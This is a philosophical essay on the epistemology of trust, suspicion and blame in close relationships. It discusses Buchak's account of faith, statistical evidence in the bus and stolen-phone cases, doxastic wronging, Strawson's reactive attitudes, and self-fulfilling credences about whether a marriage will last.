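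This account doesn't cover everything Baker and Keren describe, because someone who trusts a friend may set aside evidence they already have, as well as not look for more. In one of Keren's examples, a parent on an evening out has heard her child crying and tells her partner to stop thinking about it, because they can trust the babysitter. That is reasonable on Bayesian grounds, since children cry with good babysitters too. If she had heard a slap and dismissed that too, she would be breaking the rule of conditionalization, and it is hard to see why trust should excuse her.

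### Faith without further evidence

A person can also decline to check without believing anything against the evidence. Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, defines faith in terms of an act. To have faith that something is true, a person must take a gamble on its being true, and must prefer committing to that act over looking at more evidence before deciding.

A man who has faith that his wife isn't cheating won't hire a private investigator, open her mail, or check with her boss that she really worked late. If he comes across an envelope that he knows will either vindicate her or suggest that she has been cheating, he shows faith by leaving it sealed. He could also show faith by opening it in front of other people, provided that he has already committed himself and won't let the contents change what he does.

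Faith of this kind is separate from credence. In another of Buchak's examples, Ann and Erin are each 90% confident that Dan will keep a secret. Ann tells him hers without checking. Erin first asks a third person about Dan, and tells him hers only after hearing that he is reliable. Both tell him, but only Ann has shown faith in him. Faith can also be misplaced, as when someone confides again in a friend who has given away all her earlier secrets.

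Buchak holds that faith in a claim is rational only if the person's credence is already high enough to make acting on it the best choice, and only if it is rational not to look for more evidence. Good's theorem limits when the second condition can be met. In her standard example, the act is worth 10 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and doing something else is worth 1. With those values, Erin should tell Dan her secret unless her credence that he will keep it is below 10%. Lowering her credence from 90% to 10% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 against him. One acquaintance's opinion is far weaker than that, so she gains nothing by asking.

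If asking had no downside either, Erin could ask or not. Buchak thinks faith becomes rationally *required* mainly when people lose something by waiting. Dan might be free to talk only today, or a partner might have given an ultimatum about marriage. Even without a deadline, someone who wants to be married loses something each day she waits if the partner is a good one. Refusing to look is more likely to be right if the person would lose a lot by waiting, if her credence is already high, and if any bad news she found would be inconclusive and so might turn her against someone who deserved her confidence.

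Buchak is more doubtful about what seems the most obvious reason not to check, that checking hurts the other person. She suspects that a wife who complains of her husband's lack of faith is usually objecting to something else, either that he is more suspicious than her conduct warrants or that he doesn't value the marriage as he should. The wife would have either complaint whether or not he opened the envelope. Buchak may be right about the complaint, but the hurt still matters to his decision, because if his wife would learn of his suspicion only because he checked, checking would cause the hurt.

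Buchak goes beyond standard decision theory to argue that faith can be rational even when evidence is free. She thinks a person may reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. One simple way to model this is to start from the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a cautious wife thinks there is only a 5% chance that her husband is having an affair, and staying and leaving have the same values as before. Staying without checking is worth −10 + 20 × 0.95², or about 8.1. Now suppose a free check would turn up something incriminating for 90% of unfaithful husbands and 10% of faithful ones. After a bad result she would be 32% confident of an affair, and cautious enough to leave. Looking first is worth only about 7.2, because if she left after a bad result, she would probably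 be leaving a faithful man.

Someone who weighs outcomes in the ordinary way would stay after the same bad result, so checking would do her no harm. The cautious wife has to protect herself from a decision she would make later, on better evidence. Defenders of the standard theory take this as a sign that her way of weighing outcomes is faulty. Buchak answers that checking carries a real risk of turning up misleading evidence, and that a person may care about that risk.

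*Faith and Steadfastness in the Face of Counter-evidence* (Buchak 2017) uses the same account to explain how someone can reasonably keep a commitment after bad news. But its conditions do little to justify not checking when a spouse has strong grounds for suspicion. At 40% in the earlier example, checking is worth more than twice as much as staying without checking, even after subtracting 3 for the check itself.

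### What to look into and what to dwell on

So far, checking has looked like a practical decision. Many philosophers think it can only be that, and that the standards of rational belief apply only to how a person responds to the evidence she already has. Flores and Woodard (2023) argue instead that there is no important normative difference between responding to evidence and gathering more of it. They also point out that people criticise each other *as thinkers* for gathering evidence badly.

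Suppose a woman wants to think badly of her brother's wife and talks only to people who have fallen out with her. She allows for her sources' one-sidedness, as the ordinary Bayesian rules require, and so keeps an open mind, but only because she has avoided everyone who could tell her more. On the older view her belief is beyond criticism, while Flores and Woodard can say that she has inquired badly. That seems right, although it is hard to say how much a person ought to inquire into somebody else's marriage. Buchak notes that norms of inquiry needn't conflict with faith, since a husband can look for evidence and still have faith, so long as he has committed himself to the act beforehand.

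Friedman (2020) argues that norms of inquiry can conflict with familiar norms of belief. Someone trying to answer one question has reason to ignore many other things she could easily learn, even when her evidence strongly supports them. For example, a wife trying to find out how her husband is coping with his father's death might do better to wait before looking into why he comes home late on Thursdays.

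Attention raises a similar issue, because people partly choose what to think about. Saint-Croix (2024) explains in *The Epistemology of Attention* that attention determines much of the evidence a person gets and influences which connections she makes and remembers. A wife who watches for lateness will notice more of it, so she should allow for how closely she was watching.

Torsell reports Good's suggestion that a person's existing evidence is like a record, and that looking it up is an observation like any other, worth making if it takes almost no effort. The wife therefore has a good reason to go back over the past month once, carefully. Going over the same three Thursdays every night keeps her awake and tells her nothing new, so it shouldn't change her credence.

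She might keep her credence at 14% and still spend every evening imagining the affair. Saint-Croix (2022), in *Rumination and Wronging*, argues that discussions of how thoughts can wrong people have neglected attention, and that what someone dwells on deserves moral scrutiny as well as what she believes. Her husband might well feel wronged if he knew, even though she had never touched his phone and her estimate was fair. His complaint would be weaker if the thoughts were involuntary and she tried to put them aside.

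## Moving from a probability to blame, anger or love

Suppose a wife has weighed her evidence fairly and is 29% confident that her husband is having an affair. She can use that figure to decide whether to look further or see a lawyer, but it is less clear what feelings it justifies. If she is furious with him, she is probably furious with a faithful man. If she feels nothing, she is ignoring a serious chance that he has betrayed her. She could try to be 29% as angry as she would be if she were certain, but hardly anyone's anger works that way, and some philosophers think it shouldn't.

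### Two buses and a stolen phone

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak argues that blame should depend on outright belief, and that a high credence is not enough. She starts with a case legal scholars have long discussed, in which a bus hits a woman's car at night. The woman can prove only that the bus was blue and that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in town. In a companion case, the bus is green and two companies run equal shares of the green buses. A witness who is wrong a quarter of the time in such poor light says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company. A civil claimant usually has to show only that her claim is more likely than not. Yet most courts would reject the claim against the Blue Bus Company, where the probability is 80%, while a court could accept the claim against the Green Bus Company, where it is 75%.

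Courts may have reasons that apply only to them, so Buchak adds a private case. You leave a seminar room to get a drink, and while you are out someone steals your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You hardly know them, but suppose you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should then be 10/11, or about 91%. In another version, men and women steal phones equally often, and a witness who is right nine times in ten tells you she saw Jake take it.

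| Evidence | Credence | May you believe it and blame someone? |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs 80% of the blue buses | 80% | No |
| A witness who is right 75% of the time names the company | 75% | Yes |
| Men steal phones ten times as often as women | 91% | No |
| A witness who is right 90% of the time names Jake | 90% | Yes |

If you accused Jake because of the statistic, he could fairly reply that you know something about men but nothing about him in particular. Buchak thinks that if you had to bet on who the thief was, and only money were at stake, the statistic should lead you to bet on Jake. But she thinks you shouldn't believe outright that he did it, or blame him for it.

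A plausible explanation is that the witness accuses Jake because he took the phone, whereas Jake would be a man whether or not he took it. This gives a better argument to the surgeon who objected when his wife counted his profession against him. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether anything he did produced the evidence. His wife could use a survey of surgeons to set her prior, but she wouldn't be justified in blaming him for its findings.

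### Trouble for thresholds and for credence alone

The bus cases are a problem for the threshold view. If a probability of 75% meets the threshold, so does 80%, so the view can't permit belief about the green bus while forbidding it about the blue one. Letting the threshold rise with the stakes doesn't help, because the stakes are the same for both buses.

A person can lose a belief even as her credence in it rises. Buchak imagines Kelly, a game show contestant who thinks that another contestant hates her and will choose the winner. Kelly is 95% confident that she won't win, and believes it. Then she learns that a fair lottery with 100 tickets will decide the winner instead. Her credence rises to 99%, but now she believes only that she is very unlikely to win.

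Statistical credences aren't necessarily easier to overturn with new evidence than other credences. Suppose a further witness, independent of the rest and right 75% of the time, names the other company in each bus case. The credence about the green bus falls from 75% to 50%, while the statistical credence about the blue bus falls slightly less, from 80% to 57%. Buchak concludes that nobody could tell from a person's credences alone what she may believe, because credences don't distinguish causes from correlations.

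Philosophers who want to do without outright belief must explain blame another way. The simplest proposal is to multiply how bad an act would be by the probability that the person did it. Buchak compares a 99% credence that someone stole a candy bar with a 20% credence that someone stole from a hungry orphan. Most people would feel mild indignation at the first suspect and none at the second, even if the multiplication gives the second case a higher score.

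She also offers a test for cases in which doubt seems to soften blame. Suppose an affair would deserve 100 units of anger and a lie about money deserves 29, and the wife is certain her husband told the lie. If credences set the amount of blame, the wife should feel the same about the lie as about the 29% chance of an affair. She would more likely be cross about the lie and frightened about the affair.

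A more careful proposal treats blaming as a choice with good and bad results. If blaming an innocent person is nine times as bad as blaming a guilty one is good, blame is worthwhile only above a credence of 90%. This explains why people want more confidence before making a graver charge, since wrongly blaming someone for a grave act does more harm. But the proposal gets the stolen phone case backwards, implying that you should blame Jake on the statistic, at 91%, and be exactly undecided after hearing the witness, at 90%.

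A defender of credence can add a penalty for blaming people on statistics alone. Buchak replies that a high enough probability would outweigh any finite penalty, and she thinks that even if 99.9% of people like you stole, she couldn't blame you for stealing on that basis. She grants that making the penalty very large and accepting rare exceptions would not change ordinary practice much, but thinks it would obscure why the blame was out of place. Someone who believes that Jake did it has taken a stand on his guilt, which is closely tied to blaming him in a way that merely having a high credence is not.

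Requiring certainty before blaming anyone would also avoid the problem, but few people could live by that rule, because a reliable friend's word would never be enough.

### An office where nearly everyone gossips

*Statistical Resentment*, by Enoch and Spectre, gives an everyday example. Suppose that 95% of your colleagues badmouth each other behind their backs, and you have heard nothing about Dana. It would be ridiculous to resent Dana for badmouthing you, although you should be about 95% confident that she has. Now suppose that only half of your colleagues do this, but a friend who is right nine times in ten says she heard Dana badmouthing you. You should be less confident than before, at 90%, but resenting Dana makes sense.

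Enoch and Spectre collect similar cases to find out how far the oddity extends. It affects praise as well as accusations. Even if analytic philosophers commonly had the courage to speak truth to power, it would be silly to praise two particular philosophers for their courage on that ground. It doesn't affect every use of statistics, since a doctor who ignored statistics in making a diagnosis would be negligent. It can also arise when the evidence is about an individual rather than a group. A wife may know from ten years of experience that her husband will forget their next anniversary, but she can't yet resent him for forgetting it.

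Moral encroachment raises the standard for belief, but in the case of Dana this doesn't explain why a 95% statistic fails to meet the standard when a 90% witness meets it. It also explains little about praise, where the stakes are lower. And most defenders of moral encroachment don't apply it to credences, yet Dana might be almost as offended to hear "You have probably been badmouthing me" as to hear the accusation without the "probably".

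Another suggestion is that resentment requires knowledge, which statistics can't provide. For example, people seldom claim to know before the draw that a lottery ticket will lose. The suggestion would rule out resenting Dana, but it doesn't explain the forgotten anniversary, because the wife may well know what her husband is going to do. Its supporters often also claim that statistics alone can't justify any belief. Enoch and Spectre give a counterexample. You presumably believe that your closest friend's bank card has a different four-digit code from yours, and this seems reasonable even though your only evidence is how many codes there are.

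They have more success with explanations that any Bayesian could accept. In one example, you work in both a law school, where badmouthing is common, and a philosophy department, where it is rare. You have similar evidence of badmouthing by one colleague from each, and it isn't enough to justify resentment. It would be wrong to resent only the lawyer, probably because what you know about her already includes anything you could learn from the law school's rate of badmouthing, just as knowing a husband's views can make his churchgoing irrelevant.

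The figure also applies to Dana only if she is typical of her colleagues or if she came to your attention by chance. One can also ask why you relied on the statistic alone when you could have talked to her or to someone who knows her.

None of these explanations covers every case. It makes sense to resent a stranger for pushing in front of you in a queue, even if you know nothing else about him, but not to resent him because most people in this town push in. If you had read about the gossip in a report your employer required you to read, while on holiday with no way to ask anyone, resenting Dana would still seem wrong. Enoch and Spectre accept a messy account in which different explanations handle different cases, and they allow that statistical resentment may be acceptable in a few leftover cases. The ordinary explanations largely suffice for friends and spouses, because there is nearly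 always richer evidence to use and a person to ask.

### Defending the numbers

In *Merely statistical evidence*, Silva (2023) accepts that you shouldn't believe Jake stole the phone just because he is a man, but argues that statistics can sometimes justify an outright belief. If you know that Jake has regularly stolen phones for years and that Barbara has no record, Silva thinks you may believe that Jake did it, even without a witness or a confession. He compares this to reassuring yourself that you locked the car because you nearly always do.

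On his account, the difference is what you know about Jake's own dispositions. If men in Jake's community often steal because others encourage them to, Jake may have picked up the habit, but some men there haven't, whereas his record shows that he has. The account depends on a disposition to act on one's choices, which is part of being a properly working agent, and Jake regularly chooses to steal.

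In a marriage, then, a husband's own history can support a belief that a survey of husbands can't. The probability still has to be high. A wife who knows that her husband is one of the habitual cheats imagined earlier, with a 20% chance of having an affair in any year, should be 71% confident that he is having one after finding the underwear. Silva's principle would let her count his history towards believing it, but leaves open whether 71% is high enough.

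Fassio and Gao, in *Belief, Credence and Statistical Evidence*, try to defend a version of the threshold view by changing what counts as a rational credence. Suppose one company runs 95% of the buses, and a witness who is right 90% of the time says a bus belonged to the other company. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it belonged to the larger company is still 68%. Fassio and Gao find this counterintuitive and think a person should trust the witness more. They also think that when someone has both kinds of evidence, statistics should count for less in her credence as well as in her beliefs. On their view, a person may believe something if her credence is high enough and rests at least partly on evidence that isn't statistical.

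This leads to errors. In a thousand accidents of the same kind, the larger company would cause 950, and witnesses would wrongly name its rival in 95 of them. The smaller company would cause 50, and witnesses would rightly name it in 45. Anyone who sided with the witnesses whenever they named the smaller company would be wrong 95 times out of 140. Fassio and Gao answer that betting should follow a separate estimate of the probabilities, while a credence aims first at becoming a rational belief. But a person who suspected people according to their credence would suspect the wrong party about two times in three in these cases, and the innocent party would have good reason to prefer that they used the estimate.

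Defenders of credence can also question whether outright belief is as special as Buchak claims. Enoch and Spectre note that it is odd to say that John thinks it is probably raining but doesn't think it is raining. In everyday speech, at least, thinking something true seems close to thinking it likely. If belief requires so little, blame must depend on something firmer, such as having made up one's mind.

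### Emotions that follow the odds

Buchak ends with a distinction between betting and blaming that is useful for sorting emotions. In deciding whether to take a bet, we weigh how good or bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, so even unlikely outcomes count. But when we decide whether to blame someone, we first settle what happened and then consider how bad it was, and the possibilities we have ruled out no longer affect our judgement.

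Fear, like betting, seems to depend on both the probability and the stakes. The wife has more reason to be afraid at 29% than at 4%, and a 4% chance of losing her marriage might reasonably frighten her more than an even chance of a ruined dinner. Buchak raises the possibility that fear also depends on outright belief, since to fear something is partly to see it as dangerous. Fear could depend on both. A thing is dangerous if there is a real chance that it will do serious harm, so the wife can believe outright that her marriage is in danger while being only 29% confident of an affair. Her fear needs this belief about the risk, whereas anger would require a belief about what her husband did.

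Worry is much like fear, and it can be about the past as easily as the future. Her husband either saw someone else on those Thursdays or he didn't, and she can worry about it until she finds out. If he confesses, she no longer has that to worry about, and she feels grief or anger instead.

Hope depends less closely on the odds. It makes sense only while the outcome is uncertain, but how much people hope depends mainly on how much they want something. A woman whose husband has a 5% chance of surviving an illness may hope as hard as one whose husband has a 95% chance. The probability matters more for how she acts on that hope. At 5%, she would be unwise to put off every practical arrangement.

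Uncertainty raises a different problem for anger and gratitude. Suppose someone anonymously pays a man's overdue rent, and he thinks there is a 60% chance that it was his brother and a 40% chance that it was a friend. He doesn't owe his brother 60% of his gratitude. He can be wholly grateful to whoever did it and wait to find out whom to thank. You can likewise be furious with whoever stole your phone without being furious with any particular suspect. Enoch and Spectre tentatively suggest that statistics can support attitudes to whoever fits a description, but not attitudes to a particular person. They doubt that this explains every case, since believing that a particular person has *probably* gossiped also seems objectionable.

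The wife's case is harder than the man's, because she knows whom she would be angry with but not whether he did anything. She knows she would be furious if he had betrayed her, and people who vividly imagine a betrayal often feel some of that anger already. But she would be mistaken to treat this anger as a response to something he has done, or as further evidence that he did it.

Even fear can imply a judgement about a person. Buchak describes a shopkeeper who watches a teenager more closely because many teenagers shoplift. This may be a sensible way to protect his stock, but it also comes close to calling her untrustworthy. A wife who fears what her husband will do with their savings is already judging him, though a fear of losing him would imply little about his character.

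### Engaging with a person and managing them

The philosopher P. F. Strawson drew a related distinction in his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. When people deal with each other as participants in a relationship, they are open to the reactive attitudes of resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and mutual love, which treat the other person as answerable for what he does. People can also take what Strawson called the objective attitude and see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. They may still pity or fear him, and may even love him in some ways, but they can't resent him or love him as two adults love each other.

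Strawson's grouping of the emotions corresponds fairly well to what each one requires. Fear and pity, which he says can survive in the objective attitude, need only an estimate of what someone is like or is likely to do. Resentment and gratitude require a judgment about what the person did and what they meant by it.

This may be why some people recoil from the idea of a spouse who keeps probabilities. They picture a wife who thinks her husband is 70% likely to lose his temper if she mentions his mother, so she waits until after dinner, when the figure drops to 40%. Most spouses do something similar. Strawson accepted that people sometimes step back from involvement with others, for instance to relieve its strains. But if the wife did this all the time, she would lose something, because she would choose her words only for their effect and would no longer argue with him or listen to his reasons.

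The estimate itself isn't the trouble, however, because she could also use the same 70% to hold him to account. She could tell him, "You usually get angry when I mention your mother, and I think it's unfair." The difference is that his reply could then change her mind.

### Loving someone for their qualities

Strawson's list includes love, which raises a separate puzzle because it isn't a response to any single act. A woman asked why she loves her husband may say that he is kind, funny and patient. If those qualities were her whole reason, she would have more reason to love anyone kinder, funnier and more patient, and she ought to transfer her love to that person. Philosophers sometimes call this the problem of trading up.

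If love depended on a person's qualities, a woman would have to love her husband according to her estimates of his qualities, since she never knows them exactly. After ten years she might rate his kindness at 7 out of 10, and after a month she might rate a new colleague's at 8. Even if both ratings were exactly right, hardly anyone would think she had more reason to love the colleague than her husband.

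Harry Frankfurt avoided the problem by denying that love responds to a person's merits. On his view, the person becomes important to her because she loves him. This explains why love doesn't transfer, but it makes it harder to explain why she would have good reason to stop loving a man who turned out to be cruel. Niko Kolodny proposed that the reason for love is the relationship itself. The colleague may be kinder, but he isn't the man with whom she has spent ten years. This account works well for marriages and old friendships, but less well for unrequited love or the first weeks of a romance, when there is little relationship to value.

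Perhaps qualities mostly give people reasons to begin loving someone, and a shared history gives them reasons to go on. It would then make sense for a single person to compare likely qualities when deciding whom to see again, but odd for a wife to keep making such comparisons. Much of her reason for loving her husband would be their history, which she knows far better than his hidden traits, so she needn't love him less whenever she slightly lowers her estimate of his patience. Some discoveries could still threaten her love. If she learned that he had been seeing someone else for all ten years they had been together, she would have to revise her opinion of their history as well as of him.

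### Wronging someone by a belief

The wife in these examples has not yet acted on what she thinks about her husband. Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder introduced the term "doxastic wronging" for wronging a person merely by what one believes about them. Quanbeck's *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry* describes their main example, about a man who has struggled with alcohol and has been sober for eight months. He goes to a departmental reception and is proud of not drinking, but a visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells it, and he can see from her eyes that she thinks he has started drinking again.

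He is likely to feel that she owes him an apology. Basu and Schroeder think she owes it for the belief itself. If she apologised for the look, or for not asking first, but still believed he had been drinking, he would hardly be satisfied.

Schroeder and Basu explain the wrong differently in their separate work. For Schroeder, a belief wrongs someone when it falsely diminishes them, by making their contribution as an agent seem worse or smaller than it was. Basu, borrowing a contrast from Strawson, holds that people owe it to each other to think of them as persons and not as things. Neither wants to say that morality can forbid a belief that the evidence requires. They rely on moral encroachment, arguing that because so much is at stake for the husband, his wife needs more evidence than a stained sleeve, and so her belief is unjustified as well as hurtful.

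James Fritz and Elizabeth Jackson challenge this by imagining that she stops short of believing it. Telling him that she is quite confident he is drinking again, but hasn't fully made up her mind, seems almost as bad. They also describe a man who never forms a belief about anyone, but who gives a high probability to the ugliest interpretation of everything his friends do. He seems to diminish people as much as he would by believing those interpretations. If credences can wrong people too, moral encroachment can't reconcile morality with the evidence, because a credence has no threshold for the stakes to raise. It should simply match the evidence, so morality would often forbid the credence that the evidence supports.

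Enoch and Spectre make the same point in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. Suppose the wife goes from 10% to 80% confident that her husband has been drinking. He would feel little better than if she had believed it outright, and his complaint would be the same. He might also be hurt that she didn't believe he was sober. Enoch and Spectre argue that a theory on which only outright belief is wrong therefore fails to explain what bothers him.

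One could instead accept that morality and evidence conflict, and say she owes him a better opinion than the evidence supports. But she would then have to think something like "I believe he is sober, but my evidence clearly indicates that I'm mistaken", which is close to a contradiction. Enoch and Spectre add that he probably wants her to look hard at the evidence, rather than ignore it, and see that he hasn't been drinking.

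They conclude that beliefs themselves never wrong anyone, and they look for the wrong in something related to the belief. She may have owed it to him to hear his explanation or look for more evidence. They similarly treat a second example, in which a white guest at a smart party takes the only non-white guest for a waiter. The guest draws a bad inference about one person from the make-up of the room, often because of a racist attitude. They suggest that some of the remaining hurt is real but nobody's fault. People can care deeply about whether someone finds them attractive, for example, but a person who isn't attracted to them doesn't wrong them. They admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a wife might well apologise for her suspicion, while "I'm sorry, I'm just not attracted to you" isn't really an apology.

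Quanbeck defends doxastic wronging by arguing that believing something, unlike having a credence in it, means no longer inquiring into it. By concluding that her husband has been drinking, a wife closes a question that she owed it to him to keep open. If she says that the stain makes it likely but that she is keeping an open mind, it is much less clear that she owes him an apology. A man could also wrong his wife by reopening a question without good reason, such as whether she is faithful.

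Quanbeck agrees with Buchak that people should blame someone only if they rationally believe that person is culpable, and adds that this belief is at least part of blaming them. If blaming a person unfittingly wrongs him, a belief that is part of such blame can wrong him too. Strong suspicion isn't yet blame. On this view, a wife who saw nothing wrong with her husband's drinking wouldn't wrong him in this way by believing that he drank.

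Quanbeck suspects that the credences that do seem to wrong people are badly reasoned. Some arithmetic supports this for the man with the stained sleeve. To raise her credence that he has relapsed from 10% to 80%, his wife would have to think wine on his clothes thirty-six times as likely after a relapse as after a sober evening. At a crowded reception, six times might be generous, and that would raise her credence only to 40%. Her husband could complain that she had misjudged the evidence about him, perhaps because she expected the worst, without asking her to think better of him than the evidence allows.

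This answer is less comforting when the evidence is strong. If the wine were on his breath, or two colleagues had wrongly told her they saw him with a glass, she might reasonably reach 90%. Quanbeck would say that she doesn't wrong him as long as she keeps the question open. The husband, who knows he drank nothing, might find little difference between a wife who is sure and a wife who is 90% sure and still willing to listen. But he has a chance of persuading the second, because she will listen when he explains what happened to his sleeve.

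## Predicting a relationship that depends on the prediction

A wife's opinion about whether her marriage will last may affect how she treats her husband, and so whether it does last, whereas her opinion about what he drank at a reception can't change what he drank. The American philosopher William James discussed beliefs that can affect their own truth in his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*. One of his examples is "Do you like me or not?" James thought the answer often depends on whether I meet you halfway and assume that you do. If I stand aloof until you have given me proof, he said, the odds are ten to one that you will never come to like me.

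James argued against the rule that nobody should believe anything without sufficient evidence. Someone who follows that rule with new acquaintances waits for evidence that they like him, and his waiting makes it less likely that they will. James concluded that where faith in a fact can help create the fact, a rule against such faith would be absurd.

The argument depends on the claim that one person's confidence can change another's feelings, and James was careless about it. He wrote that many women's hearts yield to a man's mere insistence that they must love him, and he didn't mention the women whom such a man frightens or bores. The size of the effect is a factual question that ordinary evidence has to settle.

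### Two forecasts that would both be right

Suppose Ruth is about to marry Leo. If her credence that the marriage will last is above 0.5, she will move for his job, raise disagreements early and get to know his family, and the marriage will have a 0.8 chance of lasting. Otherwise she will hold back, and the chance will be 0.3.

If Ruth is 80% confident that she will stay married, the chance is 0.8, and if she is 30% confident, it is 0.3, so either forecast would be exactly right. Both also satisfy the probability laws, as long as she gives the remaining 20% or 70% to a break-up. Among a thousand women like Ruth who are 80% confident, about 800 will stay married, and among a thousand who are 30% confident, about 300 will. Silver judged people's objectivity by how accurate their predictions turn out to be, but both groups' forecasts match what happens to them.

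No other credence is stable. If Ruth is 60% confident, she counts as expecting the marriage to last, so its chance of lasting is 80%. Her own state of mind is evidence about the marriage, so once she notices how confident she is, she should move up to 80%. If she is 40% confident, she should move down to 30%. Shared evidence usually brings people with different priors closer together, but two equally well-informed women who start at 45% and 55% should end up at 30% and 80%, and each will probably see her expectation come true.

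All this assumes that the chance jumps when Ruth's credence passes a half. The table shows what happens if the chance depends on her credence in other ways.

| Chance that the marriage lasts | Credences that match the chance they produce |
|---|---|
| 0.8 if her credence is above a half, otherwise 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
| Rises steadily, from 0.3 at a credence of 0 to 0.8 at a credence of 1 | 0.6 only |
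| Always equal to her credence | Every credence |
| 0.3 if her credence is above a half, otherwise 0.8 | None |

With a steady rise, Ruth's confidence still helps the marriage, but believing the chance is 80% doesn't make it 80%. If she were 80% confident, the chance would be 70%, and if she then lowered her confidence to 70%, the chance would be 65%. If she kept correcting herself, she would settle at 60%. In the last row, she takes Leo for granted when she is confident, so whatever she believes, she has reason to believe something else.

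A steady rise is probably the most realistic, since it would be strange for a tiny change in confidence to matter enormously at exactly one point. If so, Ruth has a definite answer under the Bayesian norms, and the puzzle of two correct forecasts arises only for couples whose chances jump sharply at some level of confidence.

Ruth's sister doesn't have this problem, as long as her opinion has no effect on the marriage. She can find out how confident Ruth is and use that in her forecast. Ruth can't use her own confidence as evidence in the same way, because she is still trying to decide how confident to be.

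### Where the accuracy argument struggles

The accuracy argument for the Bayesian norms assumes that a person's credence does not affect the facts. When it does, aiming for accuracy leads to odd advice.

Ruth's expected squared error is 0.16 if she is 80% confident and 0.21 if she is 30% confident. The hopeful forecast is therefore more accurate in expectation, but only because 0.8 is closer to 1 than 0.3 is to 0. Suppose instead that the marriage has a 0.7 chance of lasting if she is hopeful and a 0.1 chance if she isn't. Her expected error is then 0.21 if she is hopeful and 0.09 if she isn't. If she cared only about accuracy, she should expect the marriage to fail, and so help it to fail, because failure would be easier to predict.

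Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* discusses a purer case. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your confidence that you will manage it. Suppose that before you heard this, your confidence in success, conditional on its being true, was 50%. Conditionalization then requires you to be 50% confident, which guarantees a squared error of 0.25. Being certain of either success or failure would bring about that outcome, so your error would be zero. If your aim is accuracy, you may therefore only be certain of success or certain of failure.

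According to Carr, Hilary Greaves accepts this result because only a credence of 0 or 1 is sure to match the truth. Carr argues that a credence of 50% can be rational. You may have good evidence from your past that you tend to stay unsure in situations like this, and the teacher's news gives you no more reason to expect success than failure. It would also be strange if the same evidence supported certainty that you will succeed and certainty that you won't, but nothing in between.

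The handstand case seems to contradict Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy. Carr explains that their calculation also scores a credence's accuracy in situations where the person doesn't hold it. For Ruth, it would score the accuracy of a 0.8 credence even in a world where the marriage fails because she doubted it. The proof no longer works if we count only the situations in which she holds the credence.

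Carr still prefers the original calculation, because she thinks rational belief should match the world rather than change the world to match the belief. But she admits that Ruth can no longer use the calculation to find the credence that would bring her closest to the truth, so philosophers need some other explanation of why Ruth should follow it.

The probability laws face a similar problem. Carr takes a case from Michael Caie, in which you will manage the handstand only if you are no more than 50% confident that you will. Your beliefs would be most accurate if you were 50% confident of success and 0% confident of failure. You would then succeed, and your total squared error would be 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the best pair that obeys the probability laws, 50% and 50%. Caie concludes that it is sometimes rational to break those laws, while Carr concludes that being rational isn't the same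 as aiming for accuracy.

Greaves also found cases in which a person can become more accurate on several questions by denying something obvious. *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, by Marxen, gives a version in which Emily sees a child playing in front of her, while five other children in a nearby house can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all five will come out to play. Otherwise, each will toss a coin to decide. If Emily believes her eyes, she has one perfect credence and five of 50%, for an average squared error of 0.21. If she denies what she sees, she has one completely mistaken credence and five perfect ones, which lowers the average to 0.17. Philosophers call such trades "epistemic bribes", according to the *Counterfactualism Handout*. A wife would be taking one if she persuaded herself, against her own clear memory, that her husband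 had never lied to her, because being content would make five of her other hopes come true.

Richard Pettigrew responds that people judge Emily's case by a rule of thumb, that a belief is rational if it fits the evidence. He thinks the rule fails only in bizarre cases where a credence affects its own accuracy. Marxen replies that such cases are common. In one, a student called Sony has to take a course on mathematical proofs. He will do well if he does some unpleasant preparation, which he will do unless he becomes very pessimistic. Based on his record, there is an even chance that he will become that pessimistic. A credence of 50% that he will do badly seems right, and its expected error is 0.25. But if he were certain of doing badly, he almost surely would, and his error would be close to zero. So if the aim is accuracy, he should be certain that he will do badly.

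One could object that a student who stays at 50% isn't very pessimistic, so he will probably prepare and should expect to do well. The case works better if he could still become pessimistic later. Even so, Marxen seems right that ordinary life contains many beliefs like this, and marriage is an obvious place to look for them.

Another response, from Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, distinguishes belief from action. They hold that people try to fit their beliefs to the world, but act to fit the world to their minds. The two therefore ignore a credence's effects when they assess it, since a credence has no value as a way of making itself true. Marxen compares this to a car trader choosing between a used car and a new one with the same market price. The new one will lose value as soon as he buys it. The trader values a car for its price, whatever caused that price, but he would still be foolish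 to ignore how buying the car will change it.

Konek and Levinstein's distinction seems sensible in Ruth's case, because hardly anyone would advise her to expect a break-up just because break-ups are easier to predict. On their account, she should follow her evidence. But when the dependence is switch-like, her evidence doesn't determine which forecast to make until she has made one.

### Deciding which forecast comes true

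Perhaps Ruth can decide which forecast is right rather than discover it. Richard Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV* summarise a theory of this kind by the philosopher David Velleman. For Velleman, an intention is a self-fulfilling belief that I will do something because I have this very belief. A man who tells a waiter "I'll have the soup" is right, and he would also have been right if he had said "I'll have the salad". Describing the present correctly doesn't force him to describe the future in one particular way. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and he thinks people have it even if the laws of nature settle in advance what they will do.

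Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that getting a true belief is different from believing what is true. Ruth may be able to show that whichever outcome she believes in will probably come true, but she still wouldn't have shown that the marriage will last or that it won't. If belief aims at finding out whether something is so, she has no basis yet for either belief. Antill argues that a person in this position neither should nor can settle the matter by considering which belief would be more useful.

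In an earlier dissertation, Antill (2016) defended a more hopeful thesis, that when a belief is self-fulfilling people ought to believe whatever would be best if true. Antill holds that in such cases the reasons that make an outcome good can also be reasons to think it will happen, though this sounds like wishful thinking. In Ruth's case, the good things about a lasting marriage might be her reasons for working at it. If she usually acts on her reasons, they are also evidence that she will work at it, and so that it will last. Someone who had often abandoned things she valued couldn't reason this way with much confidence.

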